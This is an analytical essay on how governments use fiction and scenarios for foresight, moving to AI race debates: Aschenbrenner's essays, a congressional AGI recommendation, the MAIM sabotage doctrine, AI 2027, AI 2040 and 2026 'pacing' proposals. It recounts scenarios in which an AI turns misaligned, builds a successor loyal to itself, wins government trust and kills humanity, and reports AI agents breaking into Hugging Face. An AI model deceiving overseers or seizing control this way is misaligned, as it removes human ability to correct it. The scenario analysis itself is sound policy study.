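The Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, works with Arizona State University on a more structured method called threatcasting. Participants begin with technical research, economic and social trends, expert interviews and some science fiction. A small group then invents an ordinary person living in the near future and introduces a threat. Threatcasting Lab's *What the Heck Is Threatcasting?* (2019) describes an example in which Harriet Downs, a London commodities trader in 2027, becomes the target of weaponised AI, and the group works through what happens to her and the people around her.

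The group then works backwards to the present. It lists "flags", events that would suggest this future was getting closer, and proposes ways to prevent the threat or reduce the damage (Threatcasting Lab, 2020). The flags may be the most valuable part, because an agency can watch for them and anyone could later test the method with little effort by counting how many had appeared.

Some of the results became graphic novels for soldiers. In the 71-page *Invisible Force*, set in 2030, drought leads to war between two African countries, and an American information specialist has to counter a false story that US troops are giving refugees tainted vaccines. American forces in these books do not always win neatly and sometimes suffer heavy losses. An officer at the institute said this was deliberate, because the aim was "to prevent strategic surprise for the Army" (quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic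 Scientists, 2018).

The Army set contractors a much easier target, one that almost any readable comic about a future war would meet. Its request for bids asked for stories that would help it imagine operations ten years ahead and prompt discussion of them, according to Information Professionals Association's *Army Cyber Institute Employs Comic Books to Promote Discourse*.

### NATO and Britain

NATO published an anthology, *Visions of Warfare 2036*, in 2016, and marked its 75th anniversary in 2024 with *NATO 2099*, a graphic novel that editors assembled from contributions by 34 writers. Florence Gaub of the NATO Defense College, who coordinated the project, told The Parliament that it dealt with the "fringe future", which is not necessarily likely but which people are not looking at. She considered it significant that many writers had independently imagined conflict at sea, with underwater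 drones and submarine terrorism.

The 34 writers had probably all read about the 2022 sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines under the Baltic, and many will have seen the same films. Because of these shared influences, their agreement is weaker evidence about 2099 than if they had reached it independently, and it may mostly reflect what was in the news in the 2020s.

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory has published a collection of stories about new technology, Singer and Cole's *Stories From Tomorrow*.

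### France's Red Team and the auditors

France built the most elaborate programme. In 2019 its defence innovation agency, the Agence de l'innovation de défense, recruited about ten science fiction writers, scriptwriters and illustrators to a Red Team that would imagine threats to the country between 2030 and 2060. *Imaginer au-delà de l'imaginaire* (Fayet and Férey, 2023) describes the groups around it: a Blue Team of ministry staff, a Purple Team of academic experts, a Black Team of coordinators and a White Team of scientific advisers. Some of the writers remained anonymous because they feared criticism for working so closely with the military. The agency's *Bilan d'activités 2024* counts eight scenarios, on subjects that include neural implants, piracy and the creation of new states. The ministry has kept some scenarios secret.

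Fayet and Férey, of the research institute Ifri, found that the ministry's foresight specialists valued the Red Team for making senior officers think about neglected subjects, such as the environment. They also called it a marketing tool and reported that its scenarios had not yet spread through the ministry. Some officials thought 2040 to 2060 was too far away and could not see how the world would get there from the present. The public scenarios do not name real adversaries, which made them harder to apply.

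In November 2024 the ministry launched a successor, RADAR, with a day of discussion about a crisis set only ten years ahead, which *Anticipation stratégique* (Ministère des Armées, 2024) calls "France Fiction 2034". The shorter horizon addresses one of the main complaints of the ministry's critics, whether or not it was meant as a response to them.

France's Court of Auditors came closest to an independent evaluation of any of these programmes in its audit of the ministry's foresight work from 2017 to 2024. Theatrum Belli's *Fonction anticipation stratégique et prospective des Armées*, a summary of the audit, gives the cost as €5.83 million for the Red Team and €2.61 million for RADAR. Together they cost about four times what the ministry spent on supporting strategic research in 2024. The auditors considered both useful for making people aware of improbable events, but found their impact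 hard to measure and wanted to move some of the money to research.

The auditors also noted that the ministry's foresight work had not protected it from surprises such as small armed drones and the high-intensity war in Ukraine. This criticism applies to the whole foresight system, which employs many more people than the Red Team did. The Red Team wrote about 2030 and later, so it could hardly have warned of an invasion in 2022.

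### "A Warning from Tomorrow"

In 2018 the US Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to propose a strategy for defending the country against cyberattacks. The commission's report, published on 11 March 2020, opens with "A Warning from Tomorrow", a short story by Singer and Cole.

The main character works for a member of Congress and has to write legislation after a wave of cyberattacks on Washington. Attackers have hijacked delivery drones and air taxis and crashed them into crowds on the National Mall. Camping nearby are people who fled a toxic railway accident in Baltimore caused by a failed control system. Officials say the evacuees can go home, but there is so much disinformation that "no one knows who or what to trust" (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2020). Toxic railway accidents had already appeared in Richard Clarke's book and Leon Panetta's speech.

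Cole and Singer explain that the commission feared officials would ignore its 182-page report, as they had ignored reports on terrorism before September 2001. They made the character a congressional staffer because staffers were the intended readers, and put a personal nightmare just before the list of solutions. The Internet Governance Project's *The Report of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020) dismissed Singer and Cole as "pretending to be science fiction writers".

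Congress adopted about 25 of the more than 80 recommendations in the commission's report, an unusually large share, through the annual defence act that became law on 1 January 2021. The act created the post of national cyber director in the White House and let the federal cybersecurity agency demand that internet providers identify the owners of vulnerable systems.

Well-documented reasons unrelated to fiction help explain this success. Four of the 14 commissioners, including both chairmen, were sitting members of Congress. The commission drafted legislative text, and its members attached their proposals to a bill that Congress passes every year. Some of the ideas also predated the report. Senators had introduced a bill on the agency's new power in December 2019, and the post of cyber director was a stronger version of a White House job that the Trump administration had abolished in 2018.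 In 2022 Congress adopted another recommendation, requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks. By then Russian spies had broken into several federal agencies through SolarWinds software, and criminals had caused the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

The same story preceded every recommendation, so it cannot explain why Congress accepted some and not others. Congress did not, for example, create the new House and Senate cybersecurity committees that the commission wanted, which would have taken power from existing committees. The story may have drawn readers to the report during a pandemic, but its effect on the laws is hard to see.

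### Stories that suit the client

Montgomery and Nelson argue that commissioning "futurethink", their term for using fictional scenarios for prediction, can distort what governments expect. An agency asks futurists to explore a particular scenario, the resulting work favours it, and officials then consider it more likely. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States. An official who read them all could easily have concluded that most nuclear wars would start that way, even though the analysts had simply kept choosing that opening.

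Clients may also prefer stories that flatter them. In one Red Team scenario, people retreat into personalised digital worlds, French society falls apart and civilian institutions are powerless. The army then dismantles these worlds and restores national unity. Sangar (2025) argues in *Deciphering the militarizing effect of military practices of threat forecasting* that such stories present the military as the only institution able to save the country, and that wide press coverage gives them authority. He studied the stories and how journalists received them, so his evidence does not show that French readers came to want a more powerful army.

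The Diplomat also argues that leaders accept fiction too easily when it confirms what they already think. Arthur Conan Doyle's 1914 story "Danger!" described enemy submarines cutting off Britain's food supply, and naval strategists dismissed it. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare the following year.

Some commissioned stories are unflattering to the client. Cole wrote one for NATO's Innovation Hub in which military robot dogs malfunction in extreme heat and struggle to tell friend from foe. Governments can also study fiction they did not commission. In Germany, the government-funded Project Cassandra searched published literature for signs of coming conflict, and The Parliament credits it with spotting indicators of unrest in Algeria before protests there in 2021. Using published fiction avoids a client's influence, but a fair test of the method would also have to count its false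 alarms.

### Should novelists answer for their ideas?

Mark Jacobsen, a US Air Force colonel, thinks writers who want to shape policy should face the same scrutiny as other analysts. In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, he reviewed three novels about a war between the United States and China: *Ghost Fleet*, *2034* by James Stavridis and Elliot Ackerman, and Mick Ryan's *White Sun War*. He wrote that "accountability seems warranted" because the stakes are so high, even though a novelist who gets the future badly wrong can say it was only fiction.

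Jacobsen found that all three novels relied on "cyber magic", computer attacks that work far better than real ones. *Ghost Fleet* replaces the Chinese Communist Party with a vague "Directorate", which avoids the need to explain why China would take such risks. It also almost ignores the danger of nuclear escalation. None of the novels gives either country a sensible strategic reason for the war, and all three need a contrived event to end it. Jacobsen thought the novelists struggled because such a war would be a catastrophe with no clear way out, not because they lacked imagination. He considered this perhaps the most important lesson in the books.

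Practitioners reply that they are not forecasting. Liptak, who has published military science fiction, accepts that the genre produces countless failed predictions, but argues that it helps strategists work out which questions to ask next. Elina Hiltunen, a researcher at Finland's National Defence University, told The Parliament that people react more easily to an unlikely event if they already have a mental model of it. This defence is reasonable for a comic used to start a classroom discussion, where a wrong prediction does little harm.

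The claim that these stories only raise questions is less convincing when writers design them to produce action, as Singer and Cole did for the Solarium Commission. Cole has said he insists on realistic detail because "when you're making something up, you want people to believe you". Readers who believe the details may also come to believe the plot, and the writer is then responsible for more than raising a good question. As a remedy, Montgomery and Nelson propose that governments commission a varied set of scenarios, including commonplace ones. For example, a navy that ordered a story about winning with a railgun would also order one in which the railgun never leaves the laboratory.

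## The public record: "Situational Awareness" and the call for an AI Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a set of essays written without a client, predicts a government project to build superintelligence. He published the essays on a public website in June 2024. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its first recommendation. The public evidence consists of dates, interviews and a printed report, and it does not establish that the essays led to the recommendation.

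### An insider with a fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, retells his account that he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and that the company considered this a leak. His former colleague Aaronson, in a blog post also called *Situational Awareness*, described Aschenbrenner's essays as "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read".

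Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. That August, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a year later that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. An investor who has bet on a boom in chips and electricity profits when others come to expect it too. But anyone who sincerely believed the forecast would also have wanted to invest, so the fund is mainly a reason to check his reasoning carefully.

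### From trend lines to a government project

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first essay, Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were making that power about three times as effective each year. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He expected "effective compute", which combines the two gains, to grow another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, and models to make another jump similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes, such as giving a model tools, that let it do a job instead of only answering questions. He therefore called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

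The trends alone give a smaller number. Two threefold gains a year multiply to roughly tenfold, or 10,000-fold over four years. To reach 100,000-fold, somebody would have to build a training cluster costing more than $100 billion, which Aschenbrenner called plausible but less certain. His forecast therefore depended on an investment boom as well as on the trends continuing.

The second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI progress by doing the research themselves. Aschenbrenner calculated that companies could run AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers, and he thought these systems would fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one. Because they would have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments, he assumed that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress only ten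 times faster.

If speed rises as a power of effort, Aschenbrenner's assumption implies an exponent of one sixth, since (10⁶)^(1/6) = 10. That exponent looks modest, but nobody had observed a millionfold increase in effort, and an exponent of one twentieth would only double the speed. Aschenbrenner reported a good objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contributed so little to progress at the leading companies if extra effort mattered so much.

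In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner cited the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 people and killed tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's advantage over Iraq. He thought such a lead would probably let a country find and destroy even an enemy's nuclear forces.

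This is the weakest step in the argument. Armies still have to manufacture and test new weapons, no matter how quickly they are designed. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons that it could have used before an enemy destroyed them. Aschenbrenner acknowledged "many frictions" but did not estimate how much delay they would cause.

If superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage, so would stealing it. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, so a spy who copies the file has the model. *Lock Down the Labs* notes that Google DeepMind had rated its own protection of weights at level 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key research to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. He wanted data centres guarded like military bases and researchers working in secure rooms under constant monitoring, which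 he believed only the government could provide.

In *The Project*, the last part of the story, officials become frightened around 2026 or 2027 and ask whether they need a Manhattan Project for AGI. The leading companies "voluntarily" merge their efforts, Congress pays trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not think the government would have to nationalise the companies.

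Aschenbrenner wrote that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he was predicting an AI Manhattan Project rather than recommending one. But he also recommended starting early, adding that if the project was inevitable, "earlier seems better". He retold the story of Leo Szilard seeking $6,000 for graphite as a warning about slow officials.

### The commission's recommendation

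Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November, contains 32 recommendations, and all 12 members voted to approve it. The first recommendation is that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposes long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the items they need.

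The policy analyst Dean Ball explained in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the rating would put the government first in line for chips, transformers and anything else the project required, but would not let it seize private property. Ball thought this came close to government command over much of the industry, and he was surprised that a report of nearly 800 pages gave no justification for it.

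The essays appeared early enough to have influenced the commission's report, which was current as of 11 October, four months later. By then, people close to politics were reading them. Ivanka Trump, the former president's daughter, recommended them on social media in September.

The documents are less helpful in tracing the idea, since the recommendation cites no source for it. Ball thought it read "like an insertion" and found the terms AGI and Manhattan Project nowhere else in the report. The best evidence of its origin is in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), where Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said he had "put this idea on the table". He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress would surprise them, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. He did not say where he got the idea. Like Aschenbrenner, he imagined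 contracts with private companies, but American governments buy most of their weapons that way, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence.

Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. His interest in the subject predates the essays. He helped to chair a hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), whose transcript is dated 1 February 2024. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios a year later that he would worry more about American complacency than about a lack of regulation, but he did not discuss the proposal's origin.

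Others had suggested similar projects. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called in *Politico* for a Manhattan Project for AI safety that would bring the leading companies together under government supervision. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that allies of Donald Trump had drafted an order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) had already called the essays a synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley.

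The essays probably made the proposal easier to take seriously, and its wording may have come from them. But Kuiken could have heard the same idea from many people, and no public document shows that he took it from Aschenbrenner.

### Congress and the Genesis Mission

Congress did not create the programme in 2025, but in the defence act that became law that December, it told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, including AGI. That put AGI on the Pentagon's agenda, but it was a much smaller step than funding a race. Ball had meanwhile spent several months in the White House, where he helped draft the administration's AI plan of July 2025. The plan referred to winning a race but did not include a national project to build AGI.

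Officials took up the phrase "Manhattan Project" more than the policy. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. On 24 November President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order requires the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform, which researchers would use to train AI models for science and run AI agents that test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as fusion and materials, and 270 days to show that the platform could work on one of them.

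The order does not set a goal of building AGI, merge any companies or give them the priority rating that the commission wanted. It contains no new money, since a president cannot appropriate funds, and it makes the work depend on what Congress provides. Congress had already set aside $150 million in July 2025 for AI models for science, and in December the department announced more than $320 million of investments connected with the mission. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars, and one trillion is about 3,000 times the amount announced in December.

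The Energy Department also had its own reason to make the comparison, because it inherited its oldest laboratories from the original Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission is therefore weak evidence that Aschenbrenner or the commission influenced even the wording, and it is not the project that either described. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by 21 May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and the government had loosened its export controls. Aschenbrenner expected the project by 2027 or 2028, so it could still happen.

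### "Superintelligence Strategy" and the threat of sabotage

In March 2025, "Superintelligence Strategy" offered a rival scenario. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data. The paper argued that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be dangerous because China would act against it. If a lead in superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, as Aschenbrenner believed, that power would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded.

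They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their scenario, a state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance can respond in increasingly serious ways:

1. It spies on the project to find out how far the work has got.
2. It secretly sabotages the work, for example by having an insider or a hacker spoil a training run.
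3. It openly uses cyberattacks against the data centres or their power supply.
4. It bombs the data centres.

Each government knows that the other can do this, so neither tries to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this standoff already existed between the great powers. To make it safer, they proposed that governments explain in advance what would provoke them and build data centres far from cities. They also wanted states to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and the United States to make more of its own chips.

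The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation can wait until it has been attacked, and a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else. A government planning sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, on uncertain evidence about software running in buildings that may look like any other data centre. It may act after the intelligence explosion is already over, or act too soon, bomb a harmless project and start a war. Sabotage may only delay the work, because engineers keep copies of their models.

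MAIM also reverses Wohlstetter's advice to protect vulnerable forces. The strategy Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed requires each side's largest AI projects to stay vulnerable, because otherwise the threat of sabotage would not deter. Aschenbrenner, however, wanted to make the American project impossible to penetrate. If Washington succeeded, Beijing would lose the quieter forms of sabotage and might have to choose between bombing the project and accepting defeat.

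### What the commission knew about China

The commission's evidence did not support Helberg's statement that China was racing to AGI. Its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that China was having "mixed success". The chapter discusses a 2017 Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but a country can lead in AI without trying to build AGI. The chapter also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, which suggests nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text.

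Aschenbrenner was more careful on this point than the commissioners who shared his conclusion. He wrote that China's leadership "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning not yet fully convinced that AGI was close and important. He predicted that China would race once its leaders were convinced.

Secrecy makes Kuiken's argument for assuming a surprise more persuasive, just as it once did with fears of a missile gap. But if officials should assume that China is ahead whatever their intelligence agencies report, no evidence could reassure them. Two months after the commission's report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and Schriver called the timing "really quite helpful" for the debate on export controls. The release showed that a Chinese company could compete, but not that the Chinese government had a project to build AGI.

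The case for better security is stronger, because it holds whether or not China is racing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. The United States could protect the laboratories without announcing a race.

### Is AGI like a bomb?

Ball asked whether AGI would be more like a nuclear weapon or like electricity. No modern army can fight without electricity, but a Manhattan Project for electricity would have made little sense. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* builds on this comparison, arguing that if AI is an input to thousands of products, each combining it with different tools and knowledge, a government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry that supplies it.

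The original Manhattan Project also had a definite product. Physicists could calculate a critical mass and test in the desert whether the bomb worked. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every kind of thinking, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different standards, so officials could not tell from the definition when the project had finished.

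Ball also pointed out that somebody would have to choose between the companies' technical approaches and decide whether their many foreign employees could stay. He doubted that the United States would win a race run by governments, since China can build power stations and concentrate its chips in one place much faster.

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the analogy concerns control more than physics. If an AI system could design weapons and break into military networks, no government would leave a company's chief executive in control of it, just as none lets a company own a finished nuclear weapon. He expected civilian uses to flourish later, as Boeing's airliners followed its bombers. His argument is persuasive for a system with the powers he described, but much less so for the ordinary AI products the same companies would sell in the meantime.

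### How a race can start itself

Kannegieter warned that leaders who believe a contest is existential and will end within a few years can justify almost anything to win it. Most of his technical doubts about AI are now out of date, but this warning does not depend on them. It also points to the danger that preparing for a race could cause one, since Chinese officials can read American reports and a congressional commission had publicly recommended racing China.

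A simple model shows when this could happen. Suppose Washington values the possible outcomes as follows, on an invented scale.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

If q is the chance that China races, holding back is worth 4(1 − q) to Washington on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q. Racing is better when q is above one third. If a vivid scenario raises Washington's estimate of q from 20 to 50 per cent, Washington races, although nothing has changed in China. If Beijing values the outcomes in the same way, it sees the Americans racing and follows, which makes the scenario appear to have been right.

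If the 3 were a 5, so that winning alone was better than mutual restraint, racing would be the better choice whatever China did, and the accuracy of the scenario would no longer matter. Much of the disagreement about a race is over this number, though people often argue about evidence from China. Aschenbrenner's belief in a decisive advantage raises the number, while the risk that a hurried project would lose control of its AI lowers it.

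Aschenbrenner took that risk seriously and used it as an argument for racing. He wrote that the United States could pause for six months to make its systems safe if it had a two-year lead, but that a two-month lead would leave no time for caution. He considered a treaty fanciful because either side could break it and reach superintelligence first. His plan works only if the leader slows down and the rival does not speed up in response to the lead.

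### China's position in 2026

Some Chinese companies openly want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder has said this is the company's purpose, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive called it his company's main goal. The Chinese government's published plans have put more weight on using AI throughout the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

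A working group at the commission described this strategy in *Two Loops* (March 2026). Chinese companies release open models, which anyone can download and which need less computing power to use. Manufacturers deploy them, and the factories produce data that foreign competitors do not have. The working group warned that China might gain an advantage this way even if controls on training chips succeed. This competition is serious, but it is very different from the race to a single decisive machine that the commission, 16 months earlier, had urged Congress to win. China could still have a secret project to build such a machine, which published plans would not reveal.

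## The public record: AI 2027 and the 2026 dispute over slowing AI

Ten months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, released AI 2027, a much more detailed story about a race to superintelligence. At OpenAI he had forecast the future of AI, and he resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. Less than seven weeks after AI 2027 came out, the vice president of the United States said he had read it. In 2026 the public argument turned to whether governments should slow AI down. By then AI systems had started breaking into real companies' computers, so officials had events to react to as well as stories.

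### A forecast with two endings

Kokotajlo wrote the story with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote their material to make it more engaging. According to *AI 2027* (2025), they wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on their own tabletop exercises. The story first ended in disaster, and they then wrote a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

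The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each generation of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to help build the next. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal a model called Agent-2 for a rival company, DeepCent. By September OpenBrain is running about 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which does AI research better and faster than people. OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Someone leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is only months behind.

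In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. The successor wins the government's trust, makes a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart and kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee isolates Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds models whose reasoning people can read. The president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power, so the country can slow down without losing its lead. Humanity survives, but a small group controls the world's most powerful technology.

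Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that AI 2027 was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming for accuracy. They compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go, and argued that concrete predictions let others check later who was right. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their median, the year by which they thought AGI as likely as not, was somewhat later. The two dates differed because their estimates had a long tail of later dates. The title alone therefore suggested an earlier arrival than their median forecast.

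### What Vance said to Douthat

On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* published columnist Ross Douthat's podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Vice President JD Vance appeared on the same podcast six days later. RealClearReligion's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) describes that episode as mainly about deportations, tariffs and religion.

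When they came to AI, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," though he said he had not listened to the podcast. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because of the "arms race component". If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He said Americans might then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

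Vance's on-the-record statement, made within weeks of publication, is excellent evidence that AI 2027 got his attention. The story of Reagan's question about "WarGames", by contrast, depends on a journalist's later reconstruction. Vance's statement is much weaker evidence of what he learned from the text.

Some critics thought his answer showed that AI 2027 had failed as a warning about safety. They pointed out that competition with a Chinese company drives most of the plot, and that Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings while American AI has a chance of being safe. A reader could easily conclude that an American win matters most. Defenders replied that in the story, whether a superintelligence is safe matters more than who builds it, since Agent-4 is American and kills everyone in one ending. They also thought it remarkable that a vice president would discuss a pause at all, after Washington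 had treated new technologies as a contest with China for a decade.

AI 2027 did not give Vance his worry about China, and his earlier statements support the defenders on this point. In February 2025, seven weeks before the story appeared, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. DeepSeek's release in January had also made Chinese competition a prominent subject. The story may have made him take loss of control more seriously, but an admission of uncertainty in an interview is weak evidence of that, and he did not say he would support a pause.

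### "AI 2040" and an agreement with China

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, moved from forecasting to advice with *AI 2040*, which describes a future called Plan A. The group considers Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but claims to predict what would happen if they did. It presented the plan as a story because it believes most AI policies look worse once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed, a test it calls "scenario scrutiny".

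In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. Alexander, who wrote some of it but is not listed as an author, explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the agreement would work. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat.

1. The two governments order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and both send inspectors to the factories.
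2. They trace existing chips through sales records and look for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of the chips.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is training. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take a year or two to develop.
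4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most gifted people and use those systems to work out how to make anything smarter safe.

The missing 1.5 per cent matters because a government could use it for a secret project. Suppose a dangerous training run would take two months on all of a country's chips. On 1.5 per cent of them, it would take about 11 years (2 ÷ 0.015 = 133 months). If inspectors missed 5 per cent, it would take 40 months. Better algorithms would shorten both times. The group calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan reaches superintelligence in 2040 rather than later. Another is that arms control agreements often collapse. The United States, for example, left its 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in less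 than three years.

Such an agreement would let Washington see whether China was racing instead of guessing from a scenario. The group also gives a plausible reason for Beijing to accept, which is that China is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. But Alexander admits that the story simply assumes American leaders are wise, while other countries behave as they normally would. The group therefore does not examine one of the hardest steps, persuading a president to give up a lead.

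### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued for keeping that lead. Its essay *2028*, published on 14 May (Anthropic, 2026), describes two possible outcomes. In one, Washington has tightened chip export controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their answers, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Washington has failed to act, and Chinese companies have caught up or moved ahead.

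Anthropic wanted the United States to lead China by 12 to 24 months. It argued that in a close competition, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety checks, and governments would be reluctant to regulate them. It cited a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also supported talks with Chinese experts, but expected the talks to go best if the United States was well ahead. In its essay, Anthropic objected to the word "race" because it expected the competition to continue.

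The export controls are an effective tool. Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. But Anthropic's two scenarios differ mainly in whether Washington takes its advice. It did not describe a future in which the United States tightens the controls and China responds with more theft or with force against Taiwan, or in which an American company well ahead of China loses control of its own AI. A planner in Kahn's tradition would have wanted at least one of those. The policies it recommended would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, though a company that sincerely feared Chinese AI would recommend them too.

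### Pacing the frontier

By the summer, many people inside the leading companies were asking for a way to slow down. "Pacing the frontier", a phrase that spread in 2026, means deliberately moderating how fast companies develop the most capable AI. The table lists the events in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Anthropic publishes its scenarios for 2028 |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on AI oversight |
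| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face; AI company employees publish a letter on pacing; *AI 2040* appears |
| 26 August | The evaluator METR reports on the break-in |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warns that AI could kill everyone |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes his first essay on pacing |
| September | After a summit, the United States announces an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents |
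| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 30 September | Kokotajlo testifies to a Senate subcommittee |
| 2 October | The press reports that Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety |
| November | Trump and Xi Jinping discuss AI in Shenzhen |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second essay; Britain proposes an international compact |

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the employees who signed it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.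 In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not fitting the car with a giant rocket engine that nobody can turn off.

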